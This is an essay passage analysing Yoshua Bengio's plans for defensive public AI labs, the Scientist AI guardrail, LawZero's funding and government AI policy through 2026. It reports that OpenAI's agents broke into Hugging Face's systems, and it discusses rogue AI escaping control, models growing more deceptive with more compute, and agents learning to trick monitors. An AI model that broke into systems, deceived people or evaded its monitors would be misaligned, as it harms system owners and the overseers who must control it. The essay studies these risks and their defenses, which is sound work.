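The lead may be longer than the measured delay because, as Raschka notes, companies may have had private models at the same level earlier. But the lead doesn't protect against someone who steals a closed model, or against a rogue AI that starts inside a leading company. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026.

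### Does defense need public laboratories?

Private companies hold this lead, and they have begun using it for defense without any of the institutions Bengio proposed. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in critical software. OpenAI announced a similar program, Project Daybreak, in June. Bengio's argument that commercial goals conflict with defense was too sweeping, at least for ordinary software security.

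However, companies have found flaws much faster than anyone has fixed them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The people who maintain the software have to check the reports, and many are wrong. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34. The count does miss some successes. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that it covers only open-source software and leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products.

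AI can also write the repairs, but less reliably. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to fix six complex flaws in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. Wheeler (2026) reports in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* that the models fully succeeded only 26% of the time when a repair involved several parts of a program. Wheeler also describes a rebuttal, which found that some of the instructions told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that 86% of the repairs blocked the attack supplied with the test. Both figures may be correct, because blocking one known attack is easier than removing the underlying flaw.

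A public laboratory with a smarter AI would probably add to the list of unfixed flaws. For this kind of defense, governments might get more protection by paying people to check and install repairs.

The case for public laboratories is stronger on the question of who decides how defensive AI is shared. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that in October 2026 Anthropic merged its programs for defenders into three tiers of access. One company therefore decides which defenders can use its strongest tools, which is the kind of private power Bengio wanted to avoid. A company is also badly placed to protect the public from its own AI, because it would have to notice a failure that its safety tests had missed and then admit it. An independent laboratory wouldn't have that conflict of interest, but it would need deep access to the company's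 models. Ho and colleagues expected companies to resist giving that access, since anyone who had it might copy the models.

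## How does the proposal fit Bengio's later work?

A year after the essay, Bengio still wanted nonprofit laboratories under international control, but he wanted them to have a larger role. In 2023, he proposed that they defend people against dangerous AI built by others. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, an October 2024 paper for the Aspen Institute, a US policy forum, he asked what kind of multilateral organization should develop human-level and superhuman AI.

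Bengio names four dangers there. An adversary might use AI to make weapons, political campaigns might use it to manipulate voters, whoever controlled the first superhuman AI might use it to seize power, and an AI might go rogue. He argues that governments have to deal with all four together, because a remedy for one can make another worse. A country that races to build superhuman AI before its adversaries may be safer from their weapons, but its haste makes a rogue AI more likely, and winning would give a few people enormous power. Laboratories in different countries would help by spreading that power out.

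Bengio compares such an organization with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. CERN does research under one international agreement, and its host countries have obligations under another to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which does inspections. Member states run both bodies, though Bengio calls them nongovernmental. The comparison works less well for secrecy, because CERN publishes its results and the laboratories in the 2023 proposal would have classified many of theirs.

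The Aspen paper also gives more weight to checking that countries keep their promises. Bengio argues that nuclear treaties became possible once states had ways to verify compliance, and that nothing equally reliable exists for AI. He hopes to build the checks into AI chips, whose production depends on a few suppliers. This would address a weakness of the 2023 plan, under which China would have had to trust commitments it couldn't verify. Chips might show how a laboratory uses its computing power without exposing its research, but somebody has to develop the technology before governments can sign a treaty that relies on it.

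### An AI that predicts but doesn't act

In the 2023 essay, Bengio mentioned that an AI unable to act autonomously would be safer. In February 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues turned that remark into a research plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They propose a "Scientist AI," which explains and predicts events but has no goals of its own. It could help human scientists, check the actions of other AIs, and eventually help people build smarter AI more safely.

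The design has two parts. A world model produces theories that might explain the data and estimates how probable each one is. A second part, the inference machine, answers questions by combining what the theories predict:

P(harm if the AI acts) = sum over all theories of P(theory) × P(harm if the AI acts, given that theory).

This is the same Bayesian approach that Bengio recommends to researchers who disagree about AI risk.

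The training also differs from a chatbot's. An ordinary language model first learns to predict the next word, so it learns to imitate people, including their biases and lies. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Bengio described training on mostly the same text but with labels that separate what somebody said from what is known to be true, such as a mathematical proof or a scientific measurement. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the AI has to explain why they write it, and the best explanation is that they are mistaken. It should then answer a question with a probability and an indication of how far to trust that number. The probabilities should be calibrated, so that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

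To see how such a system could stop another AI, suppose an agent asks to install a software update on every machine in a hospital. The Scientist AI has two theories. According to the first, which it considers 95% likely, the update is genuine and has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm. According to the second, somebody has tampered with the update, and the chance of harm is 20%. The combined chance is

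0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.20 ≈ 0.011, or 1.1%.

If the hospital's limit is 1%, the guardrail blocks the update, and the agent might propose trying it on one machine first. An AI that relied only on the most likely theory would have reported 0.1% and let the update through.

People have to choose the limit. If the hospital considers serious harm 100 times as bad as a delayed update, the right limit is 1%, because at that point the expected harm from acting equals the harm from waiting. A limit on each action isn't enough for an agent that takes many actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing harm, the guardrail will allow all of them, but the chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The limit would have to be tiny for catastrophes, and it is very hard to test whether an AI's one-in-a-million estimates are accurate.

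### Can it stay free of goals?

Bengio wants a Scientist AI to have no preference about the outcomes it predicts, just as a weather model has none about rain. But people act on predictions. An election forecast can influence voters, so an AI trained on the results of its own forecasts might learn to make them come true. To prevent this, Bengio and his colleagues would keep the training objective independent of the AI's interactions with the world. They would also ask the AI about an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. The problem seems smaller for a guardrail, because the question of what would happen if the agent went ahead is already hypothetical.

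They also argue that the training has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, so extra computing power should bring the AI closer to it. They contrast this with experiments in which current models became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power. But any real system will only approximate the best solution, so we can't use a proof about perfect training to estimate its errors in unfamiliar situations, where people would most need the guardrail.

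Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate" because he had no idea how to solve the problem. In April he told Wiblin that the main reason for his optimism was about eight months of mathematical work. He said he had found conditions under which an AI would have only a "vanishingly small probability" of doing something bad of its own accord. The guarantee doesn't cover people misusing the AI. Bengio acknowledged that he hadn't published the mathematics, so other researchers couldn't yet check it.

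The experiments are at an early stage too. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to adapt existing open-weight models, which is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantees. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating "core components" of the system at scale, so a complete Scientist AI was evidently still some way off.

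### Would agents outcompete it?

Even a perfectly honest predictor might lose to AIs that act. A reader of Wiblin's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum compares an army whose soldiers are told where to aim by an AI with one whose AI does the shooting. The reader thinks the second army has the advantage and expects the same in business. Wiblin raised a related doubt with Bengio, saying that companies would be investing in Scientist AI if it could be more capable than current models. Bengio replied that the companies didn't yet understand his work and were too busy competing to try a different approach.

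His other answer is to turn the predictor into an agent. A program could use it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while remaining safe, then choose an action with a high score. Bengio (2025) had already told his audience in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that the work might be a path to safe agents. In April 2026 he said that he could have communicated this better, and that he now believed the same kind of mathematics could give agents similar guarantees.

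This makes Scientist AI more useful but weakens the original reason for trusting it. A program that searches for actions likely to achieve a goal is pursuing that goal, even if the predictor inside it has none. The more actions it considers, the more likely it is to find one that the predictor wrongly rates as safe. Bengio would use the same model as both agent and guardrail so that the agent doesn't learn to trick a separate monitor, but the two would then share the same mistakes.

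The larger difference from the 2023 plan is that Scientist AI mainly makes it less likely that a careful developer will produce a rogue AI, whereas the defensive AI of 2023 was meant to protect people after a rogue AI existed. A guardrail works only if the people who run an agent install it, and Bengio told Wiblin that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove it. Scientist AI might help scientists find defenses against an existing rogue AI, but that would be a separate project, and by Bengio's 2023 reasoning the world would still need a Plan B.

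### LawZero and the lab network

LawZero grew out of Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, reports that LawZero had US$30 million at launch and more than US$35 million by August 2025. Its early backers included two funders of work on existential risk, Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute.

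In September 2026, LawZero announced that Canada and Germany would provide far more, up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). According to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026), the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computers in Canada. It still won't be enough to train a full-scale competitor to the leading models, which would cost billions.

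| | Lab network, as proposed in 2023 | LawZero, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Mostly governments, which would negotiate it together | Foundations at first, then up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany |
| Laboratories | Several, in different democracies | One organization in Montreal, with a Berlin office planned |
| Secrecy | Classified defensive methods, open research on safety | A published research plan; the board will help decide how to share further work |
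| Mission | Build AI that can defend people against rogue AIs | Build AI that is safe by design, first as a guardrail |
| Governance | An umbrella organization and a globally representative body | Its own board and a global advisory council |

Bengio has kept the nonprofit form for much the same reason. LawZero says it chose this structure to insulate itself from market and government pressure. Government pressure matters more now that two governments have promised several times what the foundations gave. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, welcomed the investment as a way to build AI "on Canadian terms," which fits poorly with Bengio's view that AI should serve everyone.

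The board is one protection against such pressure. Its chair is Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, and its members include Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Bengio told Goldman that the board members would help decide whom to work with and how to prevent the technology from becoming "a tool of domination." Unlike the members of the global body in his 2023 plan, they don't represent countries.

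The move from several laboratories to one is the clearest break with the earlier design. The reason may be practical, since a scientist can found a nonprofit but only governments can create a network under their joint control. In 2025 slides for the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors threats to the financial system, Bengio called LawZero "my project" and added that "many other endeavours are needed." He doesn't ask people to treat LawZero as humanity's whole defense, which would make it a single point of failure.

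### What have governments built?

Since 2023, governments have created several public bodies that do part of what Bengio wanted, the best known being national AI safety and security institutes. Canada's belongs to a government department, and BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* describes how it helps pay for joint research. Britain's AI Security Institute tests what leading models can do. Such institutes can warn about a dangerous model and fund work on controlling it, but they answer to their own governments and don't build superhuman AI to use against a rogue one.

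Some of the research funding is international. In July 2025, Canada joined a British project that offers researchers computing power and grants of up to C$1.8 million, with Bengio on its advisory board (Government of Canada, 2025). The project funds many researchers, which fits his preference for trying several approaches at once, but it has no jointly run laboratories of its own. The UN's scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report are more international, but they only assess evidence for governments and don't develop defenses.

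The funding for LawZero comes closer to the 2023 design, because two democracies are jointly paying for a nonprofit AI laboratory. It followed a wider partnership, agreed that February, to develop "secure, resilient and sovereign AI capabilities," which the Government of Canada describes in *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). In November, the two countries' ministers discussed building on that alliance, on the LawZero investment and on support for the AI company Cohere, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026). The same partnership therefore pays for safety research and promotes national industry. The lab network proposed in 2023 would have needed more members, a binding promise not to use AI for domination,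 and a global body to set the rules.

### More hope for the technology than for politics

Bengio now thinks a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is probably more likely than accidental loss of control. He told Wiblin that this is partly because he sees a technical way to prevent loss of control. His ranking therefore depends on Scientist AI working and on developers adopting it in time. If either doesn't happen, loss of control could be as likely as he feared before.

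Technical success would also leave the political problem unsolved. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) distinguishes the dangers of weak actors causing chaos, strong actors concentrating power, and rogue AIs escaping control. He argues that societies will flourish only if they recognize these as global risks and manage advanced AI as a global public good. A few months later, he described to Wiblin a possible treaty in which a group of countries, democracies at first, would promise to develop AI safely, share its benefits and never use it to dominate others. These terms resemble the conditions he set for the laboratories in 2023, and he gives a similar reason for them, that a diverse coalition can better withstand one bad member.

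In September 2026 Bengio asked the UN Security Council for stricter rules. He wanted governments to license the most powerful AI, as they do medicines and aircraft, and to require liability insurance and reports of security incidents. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports that he joined another appeal in October, which called for an international regulator and for AI breaches to be made public. The regulator would inspect other people's AI, so it resembles the rule-setting body in his 2023 proposal more than the laboratories.

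Bengio doesn't expect governments to regulate AI sufficiently in time, even though the companies themselves ask for it. In his open letter of 8 October, he recalls that the United States offered in 1946 to put the atomic bomb under international control, and that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first. But he has "never been more confident" in the path to AI that people can control, and he mentions a plan to raise billions more for LawZero.

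The letter asks researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. Bengio grants that they have more information and resources there than outsiders do, but he thinks their efforts aren't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to release. He also has an interest in their leaving, since LawZero needs researchers. In 2023, Ho and colleagues, including Bengio, worried about companies losing their safety researchers. If those researchers can still delay or stop a dangerous release, their leaving could make an accident more likely in the years before Scientist AI is ready.
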